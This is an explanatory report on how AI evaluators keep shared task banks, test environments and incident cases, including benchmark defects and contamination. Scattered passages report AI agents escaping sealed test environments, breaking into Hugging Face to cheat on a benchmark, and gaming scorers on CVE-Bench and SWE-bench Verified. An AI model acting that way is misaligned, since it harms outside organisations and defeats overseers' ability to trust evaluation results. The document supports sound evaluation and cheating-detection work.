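# Shared reference assets for AI evaluation: task banks, test environments and incident cases, and who should keep them

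## What a reference asset is, and what its custodian does

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks or situations and measures what it does. Government institutes, non-profits, universities, commercial firms and the companies that build the systems all run evaluations, and they need much the same material: tasks, simulated environments for AI agents (models that act through software tools as well as answering in text), records of past failures, and fixed items for checking the measurement itself. Any of these is a *reference asset* when several evaluators rely on it and it has to stay trustworthy over time. The body that looks after it is its *custodian*. Both are working terms, not official ones, and the functions they describe are now spread across many organisations.

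### Two evaluators, one model

Suppose Evaluator A and Evaluator B each use 100 tasks to test how well the same model repairs flaws in software. A reports that the model completed 40% of the tasks, and B reports 55%. Chance could explain some of the gap. With samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so chance alone would produce a gap of 15 points or more roughly one time in thirty. The gap has four other possible explanations, and a shared asset can expose each of them.

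A and B may have used different tasks. A *task* is a piece of work with a definite end. It consists of an instruction, the files that go with it, and a way to tell success from failure. If B happened to pick easier tasks, B's score will be higher even if neither made a mistake. A and B can check this by running the same fifty tasks from a shared bank. Ideally these would be *anchor tasks*, which the bank keeps unchanged between versions so that scores on different versions can be placed on one scale. If their scores on those fifty agree, the gap came from their other tasks.

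Evaluators A and B may also use different *scorers*. A scorer is the program, model or person that decides whether the tested model did the task. If the model repairs the flaw but breaks another feature, A's scorer might fail it while B's passes it. To catch this, both evaluators score the same batch of labelled transcripts, which are step-by-step records of old attempts for which experts have already agreed on the right verdict.

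The *harness*, the software that connects the model to the task, is easier to overlook. It includes the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the limits on time and tokens (the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes). A model with one attempt and ten minutes will usually do worse than the same model with three hours and permission to run its code, read the error and try again. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats prompt formats and settings as part of what an evaluator measures, and warns that an apparent failure may reflect a broken harness. To compare their procedures, A and B need a *reference model*, a frozen model that every evaluator tests. If they run it on the anchor tasks, with scorers they have already checked against each other, and A gets 30% while B gets 45%, the fifteen-point gap comes from their harnesses and has little to do with the new model.

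Last, the model may have seen B's questions before. *Contamination* is the presence of test material in a model's training data, which makes the score overstate ability. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* describes a milder problem, in which developers "teach to the test" by training on data that resembles a known evaluation. This makes scores less comparable even though no question has leaked. A *reserve set*, which is test material that nobody has ever shown to any model, can expose a leak. If the model scores 55% on B's old tasks and 40% on reserve tasks of the same difficulty, B has probably been measuring memory. Establishing that the difficulty is the same is hard, because the custodian can use only human testers. The set also works only once, because after the first run a model has seen it.

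### The kinds of asset

A *task bank* is a maintained collection of tasks, each with its answer key or scorer and its history of use. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, keeps a well-known one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the January 2026 update increased the number of very long tasks, which METR estimates would take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The tasks concentrate on software engineering because success there is easy to define. This focus is sensible, but it limits what can be learned from the bank about other work.

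A *challenge environment* is a runnable setting, such as a simulated computer network, in which an agent acts and a scorer judges what it did. The seal that separates the environment from outside systems is part of the asset, and somebody has to maintain it. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's Claude models escaped onto the internet during cybersecurity tests, from environments that should have been sealed, and entered live systems belonging to other organisations.

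An *incident case* is a documented real failure or misuse of an AI system that someone has prepared for testing systems or evaluators. The obvious candidate is the July 2026 incident in which agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's *Featured Research* lists an independent investigation of it, dated 26 August. To turn that report into a test, someone would have to check the record, then rebuild the situation with the same permissions and temptations and write a scorer. The check is needed because the investigators had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts this and reports that one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, called the agents' output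 often wrong or overconfident.

Evaluators also need *calibration artifacts*, which are fixed items with known values used to check a method, much as a laboratory checks its balance with a weight of certified mass. Anchor tasks, reference models and labelled transcripts all qualify. The human completion time attached to each METR task is a working but imperfect example. METR fits a curve of a model's probability of success against those times and calls the point where it crosses 50% the model's "time horizon". METR also publishes the 80% crossing, which is always much shorter. However, the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, and while the human times calibrate the scale on which METR reports models, they can't be used to check whether a second evaluator would get the same result.

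### Five roles that tend to run together

A task's *author* writes it, and its *owner* holds the legal rights to it. The custodian stores and maintains it, whoever wrote or owns it. The *evaluator* runs it on an AI system and reports the result, and the *developer* is the company that built the system. One organisation often fills several of these roles. METR, for example, maintains its suite and publishes results from it.

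An attempt to separate the roles came in early 2025, when the data company Scale AI announced a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, then the federal body for testing AI models. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* described a division of labour in which government would create benchmarks and independent entities would do the technical testing, sparing governments the cost of building their own test facilities. A developer could test once and, if it wished, share the result with safety institutes in other countries. But the announcement also said that the institute and Scale's research lab would develop the evaluations jointly, so Scale would help write the tests as well as run them. It did not name anyone to keep track of versions or withdraw outdated tests.

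Combining these roles can create conflicts of interest. An evaluator that is also custodian has a reason to leave a faulty task in place, since removing it would affect published results. A developer that holds the tests for its own models can train towards them, deliberately or not. Authors may be slow to admit that their test has worn out. These problems can arise without bad faith, and a small field may have no choice but to combine roles. It helps to know which role an organisation is acting in when it makes a decision about a test.

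### The custodian's duties

There are six: store, version, protect, release, correct and retire.

The custodian has to store the questions, the scorer, the recommended harness settings, any human results, and a log of which models have been exposed to which tasks. Without the log, nobody can know whether a reserve set is still unseen. The custodian also has to number every version, and every published score should state the version it belongs to. METR's January suite, for example, is labelled Time Horizon 1.1, and a reader comparing an older figure with a newer one needs to know that seventeen very long tasks were added in between.

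Protecting an answer key once meant mainly keeping it off the public web and away from developers. The Hugging Face break-in showed that the system under test may also try to get it. One of the stronger protections available is the *secure enclave*, a hardware-protected computing area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read and whose software outsiders can verify.

Release means deciding who receives which part of an asset and on what terms. Correction means repairing a wrong answer key or a broken environment, then telling everyone who used the old version so that they can rescore. These duties conflict with protection. The fewer people who see a task, the fewer can notice that its answer is wrong, so a custodian cannot keep an item completely secret and also have outsiders check it thoroughly.

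The custodian retires a task when it has leaked, or when every current model passes it and it no longer distinguishes between them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a comparable rule for audit findings, that each should state its assumptions and expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. There is no obvious reason to apply a less strict rule to a test than to the findings that rest on it.

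### Why the question became pressing in 2026

For years a custodian was not essential, because few organisations outside the developers had enough access to produce results worth comparing. That changed over a few months. In May the US government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026). In September, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

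On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document. The signatories undertake to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*), but they did not agree on who that should be. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and leaves the companies to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore honour the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. The gap she describes is real, although she runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and so has an interest in stricter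 rules.

The arrangements that followed already differ a great deal. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees broad internal access and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones, each has its own terms. Apollo gets four months inside the company but may speak only to staff OpenAI selects, while Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that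 no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Evaluators have been trying to write such standards. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter dated 18 September 2026. They ask for evaluators who are independent of the developer, open about their methods, protected from retaliation and given the access of a senior employee. They also want each developer to embed several organisations and let them publish where their conclusions differ. That last request makes shared assets more necessary, because published disagreement helps readers only if they can tell whether the evaluators disagree about the model or used different harnesses. The signatories don't ask for common test material, though they call their list of conditions incomplete.

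Evaluators are also poorly placed to build that material themselves. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and got four, according to NPR. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, says an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator with four days can run a well-kept set of tasks that already exists, but cannot write new tasks, try them on people and check a scorer. Shared assets would remove one source of disagreement, which has some value because, as the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR, every step from a single model to a system to many interacting agents adds variance to the result. They would not fix the shortage of time or make up for a developer's refusal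 to show its training data.

Published accounts show no single body that holds all three kinds of asset for others to use. METR probably comes closest, with a task suite and several incident investigations, but those investigations would have to be turned into cases before other evaluators could run them. Scale AI has helped write a question set, Humanity's Last Exam, and a framework for stress-testing agents that browse the web, but its announcement doesn't mention incident records. Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation*, a project whose contributors include Carnegie Mellon University, lists standardised benchmarks, open-source tools and technical sandboxes as goals. The lack of a published account is weak evidence, since a government institute could well keep private collections of all three without disclosing them. Even then, evaluators outside that institute would have to gather material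 from several places, on each provider's terms.

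## Task banks: contents, quality control and retirement

### The record of one task

The custodian of a task bank keeps a record for every task, consisting mainly of a prompt, files, a reference solution and a scorer. One example is pylint-4551, a task in SWE-bench Verified, which is a bank of 500 software repairs taken from open-source projects. The prompt is a complaint from a user of pylint, a tool for checking Python code, that its diagram generator ignores type hints, the notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. The files are pylint's code before anyone fixed the problem, and the reference solution is the fix that a programmer wrote at the time. The scorer consists of two sets of automatic tests, which the model never sees. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), one set fails on the old code and passes once the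 problem is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, so it catches a repair that breaks something else.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same parts (instruction, environment, tests and solution) as a common format, and converts more than 80 benchmarks to it. Connecting 80 benchmarks to 22 agents pair by pair would take 1,760 pieces of software. With a common format it takes 102, one for each benchmark and one for each agent.

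Those parts are enough to run a task, but maintaining it takes more information. The human completion time measures difficulty independently of any model, provided the record also states who did the task and whether the time was measured or guessed. The record also needs a version number, and the task author's name in case someone disputes the answer. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, plans to record who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and why the bank includes it. It already asks its suppliers whether a language model wrote or translated any part of a prompt. This matters because if a model helped to write a prompt, at least one model has already seen it.

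The exposure log is the hardest part of a task bank to reconstruct later. For each run, it should record the date, the model, how the prompt was sent, and what material left the custodian's control. A log that only counts runs loses useful information, because a model exposed only to the prompt has learned much less than one also exposed to the reference solution.

### Practice, official and reserve pools

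A custodian can't let developers practise on a task and also keep it secret from them, so large banks divide their material. The best documented example is AILuminate, MLCommons' test of how well chatbots resist prompts that seek dangerous, illegal or otherwise harmful answers in 12 categories. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 prompts for the English version, with 1,000 per category for practice and another 1,000 per category for official grading. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, so a developer whose practice score is much better than its official score has probably tuned its model to the practice prompts.

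MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four tests built from this material:

| Test | Prompts | Terms for the prompts | Scorer | Publishable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open licence | Open-source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | MLCommons licence | Open-source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons licence | MLCommons' private one | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | MLCommons' private one | Yes |

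The AILuminate family now includes other languages and attempts to break through a model's safeguards, and has grown to 59,624 prompts and 477 images. MLCommons reports in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* that it has run the family on 109 models.

Published accounts of the pools differ slightly. Ghosh and colleagues write that the public tenth comes from the practice half, and that MLCommons supplies the rest of that half on request. On its website, MLCommons describes the demo as a 10% sample of the official test and calls all 12,000 practice prompts public. The most likely explanation is loose wording, but if the demo does come from the official test, 1,200 official prompts are on the open web.

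Besides these pools, MLCommons keeps reserve prompts to rotate into the official test, but it has not published how many. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used some of them in a sealed test of a Google model, so those prompts have left the reserve.

ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, sorts its puzzle sets by who could have seen them. Anyone can read the public set. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set through the companies' interfaces, which sends the puzzles to the companies' servers. It keeps the private set for competition entries that run offline. By this standard, AILuminate's official prompts are semi-private because they also reach commercial models through hosted services, and only its reserve prompts are private.

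Dividing a bank also lets the custodian check for leaks. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains FrontierMath, a bank of very hard mathematics problems whose top level is Tier 4. OpenAI, which funded the bank, could see 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch then used to score Tier 4, and Epoch held out the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the held-out ones. A leak would produce the opposite pattern. However, Epoch did not find the difference statistically significant, and a modest leak could easily go undetected with so few problems.

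### How often respected banks proved defective

SWE-bench Verified exists because the original SWE-bench was faulty. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept the 500 that passed. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked what they flagged.

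They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct work. For example, the tests for the pylint task import a function called get_annotation, a name the original programmer chose but the prompt never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In 26 problems, the tests were too broad and checked for things the prompt had not asked for. The remaining seven had various other faults.

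The 59.4% does not apply to the whole bank, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model was failing. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500. That is a minimum, since nobody re-audited the 362 problems that o3 could solve, and tests that accept incorrect solutions would most likely be among them. If the 82 really were unsolvable, an honest score could not exceed 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered a detail from the project's release notes. A faulty task can therefore reward a model for having seen the material before.

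OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the bank was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Again, both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

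The best models were by then passing 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some broken tasks must therefore be passable. One reason is that some tests check too little and accept an incomplete repair, which was the engineers' most common complaint in the audit and affected 9.4% of the bank. These tests raise scores while narrow tests lower them, so a custodian can't correct for both by adding a few points to everyone's result.

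FrontierMath is the most instructive case because Epoch AI had already estimated its error rate. Mathematicians reviewed every problem before it entered the bank. Epoch then had a random subsample reviewed again and found that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a second version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 removals from the original 350 problems.

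The two estimates for this bank, 5% and 42%, may differ partly because the reviews counted different things as errors, but most of the gap probably reflects how thoroughly the reviewers checked. A low published defect rate is weak evidence of quality unless the custodian also describes how reviewers looked for defects. Random sampling reduces the risk of checking an unrepresentative set of problems, but it doesn't stop a reviewer from accepting a wrong proof that seems convincing.

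OpenAI has an interest here too, since a developer looks better when its model's failures are blamed on flaws in the test. Both of its coding audits started from signs of trouble in models' attempts. In its favour, OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified and retracted its support for SWE-bench Pro, although it could have claimed a higher score on a cleaned-up version instead. Independent auditors have since flagged the two examples of bad grading that OpenAI described in most detail.

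### Auditing tasks automatically

Those independent auditors were AI agents. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built a system in which one agent gathers a task's prompt, files, tests and other material into a standard layout. A second agent inspects this material and reports any fault in the instruction, the environment or the evaluation. Each report includes a severity grade, the file that shows the fault, and a suggested repair. A "major" fault makes the task unsolvable.

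The system reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, 14.1% in coding and 42.2% in safety, where another AI model often scores answers using a loose list of criteria. The mathematics figure seems suspiciously low given FrontierMath.

An agent can spot an ambiguous question by reading it, but it has to solve the problem to find an error in the answer key, and the most valuable problems are the hardest to solve.

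Wang and colleagues checked such reports against faults that other people had already found. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a bank of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, had independently proposed repairs covering 21 faults. The system found 14 of them and partly identified three more. It made 24 reports on those tasks, of which 58.3% strictly matched a fault on the maintainers' list. That figure understates its accuracy, because the list was incomplete. On two scientific benchmarks, however, only 50.0% and 40.7% of its reports strictly matched a known fault. The 25.7% figure therefore includes false alarms and omits real faults, and nobody knows which error is larger. The reports are good enough to help a custodian decide which tasks to review first, but not to justify deleting tasks without reviewing them.

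When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and the ranking of models changed. The choice of tasks therefore matters, but this result alone doesn't show that the removed tasks were faulty, since scores would also rise if the system tended to flag tasks that were merely difficult.

If a custodian asks two AI judges to settle a doubtful case, their agreement shows that the verdict is repeatable but not that it is right, particularly when the judges share a model or similar training. Wang and colleagues compared their system with BenchGuard, an earlier auditing tool, running both on the same Claude model. Even with credit for partial matches, each missed five of the 24 known faults in one benchmark. If both missed the same five, they would agree that the affected tasks were sound.

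Shi and colleagues show why people should review tasks that an AI auditor has already screened. They started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of attempts. An AI auditor cut these to 307. Fourteen human reviewers then cut them to a little over 110, a panel chose 100, and a last round of repairs left 82. The human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. The AI auditor had let through four tasks from a benchmark called GAIA2 that no agent could have passed, because the simulation never produced the events that the scorer required. The software that converted GAIA2 to the common format caused the fault, so a custodian also has to recheck tasks after converting them, even if they were sound before.

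### Saturation and replacement

A task with no faults can still be useless if every current model passes it. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many school and professional examinations, quantifies this. In a common version, a model of ability *θ* passes a task with probability *P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The task gives *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) of information about ability. This is greatest when *P* is 50% and falls to about a thirteenth of the maximum at 98%, though the task costs just as much to run.

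MLCommons plans to use this method to decide when to rotate AILuminate's prompts. It will retire a prompt that no longer distinguishes between systems, then recalculate the coverage of all 12 categories, the spread of difficulty and the variety of language, and commission new prompts to fill any gaps. MLCommons is still building the first parts of this system in 2026, so there is no record yet of how well it works. Benchmarks' low longevity scores show why such a system is needed. Under BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks that MLCommons cites, 26 benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100. AILuminate scored 75, though MLCommons has an obvious interest in publicizing that result.

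AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving almost all of it in 14 months. When it came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the technology outlet QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48 problems (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, according to OpenAI's announcement as cited by the software company Vellum. The corrected tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

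In its correction, Epoch repaired 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had wrong stored answers, a solver who answered every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the old version, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was already well over half of that maximum. Part of the rise to 97.6% would then come from fixing the bank, and readers need rescaled scores to separate that from progress in the models. Tier 4 was probably closer to saturation in the spring of 2026 than it appeared from its published scores.

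Harder tasks are the usual replacement, and Epoch AI has taken this approach about as far as possible. Its *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of 50 questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. AI had solved three by the end of July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Because the answers are unknown, there is no answer key to leak or get wrong. But the scorer has to recognise a correct solution without a key, and a problem stops being a useful test once anyone publishes a solution. Few other subjects have a supply of unsolved questions whose answers a custodian could check as cleanly.

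### What it costs to keep a bank supplied

Suppose a bank holds 1,000 tasks. Each test uses 100 of them, evaluators run ten tests a month, and the custodian retires a task after five exposures. That makes 1,000 exposures a month out of a total of 5,000, so the bank lasts five months. After that, the custodian needs 200 new tasks a month, because each task can be used five times.

If the custodian spreads use evenly across the bank, every task retires in the fifth month and none retires earlier. A custodian who waits for the bank to shrink before hiring writers will therefore have no tasks to offer in month six.

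A custodian who wants 200 sound tasks needs 300 drafts if reviewers reject a third, as Shi and colleagues' reviewers did with the hardest candidates. With five reviewers per draft, the number OpenAI used for SWE-bench Pro, that makes 1,500 reviews. If a review takes an hour and a draft takes a day to write, reviewing would occupy nine or ten people full-time for a month, and writing would occupy about 15 more. Timing humans on the tasks would add to this. The writing and review times are invented, and they are far too low for some banks, because a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours just to solve.

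Running the tests is cheap by comparison. Shi and colleagues spent a little over $300,000 on computing for about 318,000 attempts, roughly a dollar each. At that price, the invented bank's 1,000 runs a month would cost about $1,000, though long tasks would cost much more. Nearly all the expense is skilled labour, which is needed every month. A one-off grant therefore pays for a bank that starts to lose its usefulness as soon as evaluators use it.

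The custodian can make the bank last longer by using fewer tasks per test. With 50 instead of 100, the bank lasts ten months and then needs only 100 new tasks a month. But the results are less precise. For a model that passes about half the tasks, the standard error rises from 5 percentage points to 7. Whether this matters depends on the test's purpose. Shi and colleagues found that three well-chosen tasks per benchmark were enough to reproduce most of the ranking of systems, with an average correlation of 0.92. That could be enough for a buyer choosing between models, but three tasks are too few to tell a regulator whether a model's performance has crossed a fixed threshold.

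Custodians could also save money by retiring tasks when they become worse at distinguishing systems, as MLCommons intends, instead of after a fixed number of exposures. An official AILuminate test uses all 12,000 prompts, so a limit of five exposures would use up the entire set every five tests, which no custodian could afford. But a decline in a task's performance becomes visible only after some scores have been distorted. For tests that inform a decision to release a dangerous model, a fixed limit therefore seems better, even though it wastes good tasks.

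MLCommons also hopes to have more people write prompts. It bought its first prompts from three contractors, and it now wants volunteers from member organisations and vetted members of the public to write alongside its staff and hired specialists. This should make the prompts more varied and cheaper, but more people would know what is in the secret set. The exposure log tracks models, so it would not show whether an author had leaked prompts.

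## Challenge environments: what has to be maintained when the test is a place

Unlike a written question, a challenge environment changes when it is used. The agent creates files, changes settings and stops programs, and those changes carry over to the next run unless somebody undoes them. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) call tests with this kind of lasting setting "stateful" in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The custodian of a stateful test has to maintain software as well as tasks, and software can stop working even when nobody changes it.

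### The parts of an environment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one of the best-described examples, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The agent begins with access to the network and a set of standard security-testing tools. It has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, and the route AISI laid out takes 32 steps across several machines. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. An environment like this has six parts:

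| Part | What it includes | A change that alters the test |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Servers and desktops, each with particular software versions | A security update closes the hole that the agent should find |
| Accounts | Users, passwords and permissions | A stronger password blocks a step |
| Data | The target and the ordinary files around it | Fewer irrelevant files make the target easier to find |
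| Network rules | Which machines can reach each other, and the internet | An open connection lets the agent look up the answer |
| Starting state | All of the above at the moment the agent begins | Leftovers from an earlier run give the agent a head start |
| Scorer | Checks on the final state, or on steps along the way | A looser check passes an agent that took a shortcut |

The custodian should also record what the environment lacks. Nobody defends the network in The Last Ones, and the agent is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore claims only that a model that completes the range can attack small, weakly defended networks it already has access to.

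AISI plans to add active defences. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) calls on other evaluators to do the same, but warns that such tests cost much more to build and depend on the defenders' skill. The tests would also be harder to repeat, because human defenders learn from each attack and a custodian can't undo that learning.

*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test in which the AI system is the defender. The test, which has not yet been built, would copy the network from the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The system would get the logs, alerts and helpdesk complaints that a security team would have had, including late and false alerts. A custodian would have to preserve those errors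 as carefully as everything else, because removing them would make the test easier.

### What to freeze, rebuild and log

The usual way to freeze a machine is to save an image, a complete copy of its software and files, and to start every run from that copy. McFadyen and colleagues did this for Terminal-Bench, giving each attempt its own isolated container. Without a clean start, Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model use the progress a different model had already made on the target, saving time and money. They rightly present this as a warning about real attacks, but it also means that the later model's result partly measured the earlier model's work.

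An image of a test environment doesn't preserve anything outside it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, found that agents in its tests used the internet mostly to install extra software packages. Those packages change from week to week, so a repeatable test needs a dated copy of them inside the environment. Internet access also lets agents cheat. In one CAISI test, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to repair a software library, but it installed a newer version and read how the maintainers had fixed the fault. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in cybersecurity tests to package installation and approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

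The custodian will eventually have to rebuild the environment, because security certificates expire, hosting services change, and old software stops running on new machines. Two good checks on the rebuilt version are to replay the reference solution and to run an agent that does nothing. Something has broken if the replay fails, and the scorer is at fault if the idle agent passes. Scorers do break in practice. McFadyen and colleagues used only 86 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks because the scorers for the other three did not reliably return a score.

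Evaluators should log the version of the environment, the exact model, the limits on the run and the internet setting for each run. They often leave these details out. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on the benchmarks they studied and found that 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit. CAISI found no clear preferred internet setting in the documentation for SWE-bench Verified, so it learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran the benchmark without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access.

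A model's name can be ambiguous too. Some people argued in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was hardly better at cybersecurity than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to the fact that two versions of Mythos Preview shared the name, and only the earlier one performed similarly to GPT-5.5.

### What a score on The Last Ones measures

In AISI's tests, the earlier version was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

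With only ten attempts, chance would produce a gap of three or more completions about a quarter of the time even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Results on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems, give some further evidence of improvement. The earlier version could not complete it, and the later one completed it in three of ten attempts.

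A count of completions leaves out most of what happens in a long run, so AISI also counts the steps completed. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, never finished The Last Ones but averaged 16 steps. The earlier Mythos Preview averaged 22, and much of its advantage came from the three runs it finished. Its ten attempts totalled 220 steps, of which the three complete runs account for 96, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

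Counting steps also treats them as equal, even when one would take a person ten minutes and another three hours. Where later steps depend on earlier ones, a single obstacle can prevent evaluators from measuring an agent's ability on everything after it. The earlier Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections of Cooling Tower, so AISI could not tell how well it would have attacked the industrial equipment.

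A fixed list of steps suits an agent that follows the designer's route. Irregular, a company that builds tests for AI developers, instead uses attack trees in its *CyScenarioBench*. An attack tree maps the possible routes and the conditions an agent must meet before each step. Scoring this way can credit more than one approach, but it leaves the custodian with more routes to keep working. Cai and colleagues would score only outcomes, regardless of method. That is reasonable for their design, in which an agent must produce several separate findings. But The Last Ones has one final outcome, the stolen data, and by that measure every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero.

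A low step count may also mean that the agent ran out of tokens. AISI allows 100 million per attempt, and the earlier version of Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that the later version levelled off within the limit, with an average step count that was high but short of the full 32. Three of the five models they studied on the range were still improving when they ran out of tokens.

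### Checking how the agent got there

A scorer that checks only the final state can confirm that something happened, but not how. In CVE-Bench, for example, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and prove it by causing a specified effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. CAISI found that some models instead overwhelmed the server with data until it stopped responding, and the scorer recorded a success.

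Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, call this cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, explains that the definition depends on the evaluator's intent because an unintended solution spoils the measurement whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule.

CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it built a system of AI reviewers, which it describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Each reviewer model gets the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count. It reports any cheating, rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and points to the relevant messages. CAISI combines the scores of several reviewers, and for its published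 results it counted detections with an average confidence of at least 5. People then checked each case of successful cheating.

At least 4.8% of the runs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench succeeded through cheating. On Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, each type of cheating succeeded in between 0.1% and 0.3% of runs. Several models found loopholes in the same few CVE-Bench tasks, which suggests that the tasks were at fault more than any one model. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. CyberScoop reports that AISI later tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for cheating on cybersecurity challenges, and that all of them cheated to some extent.

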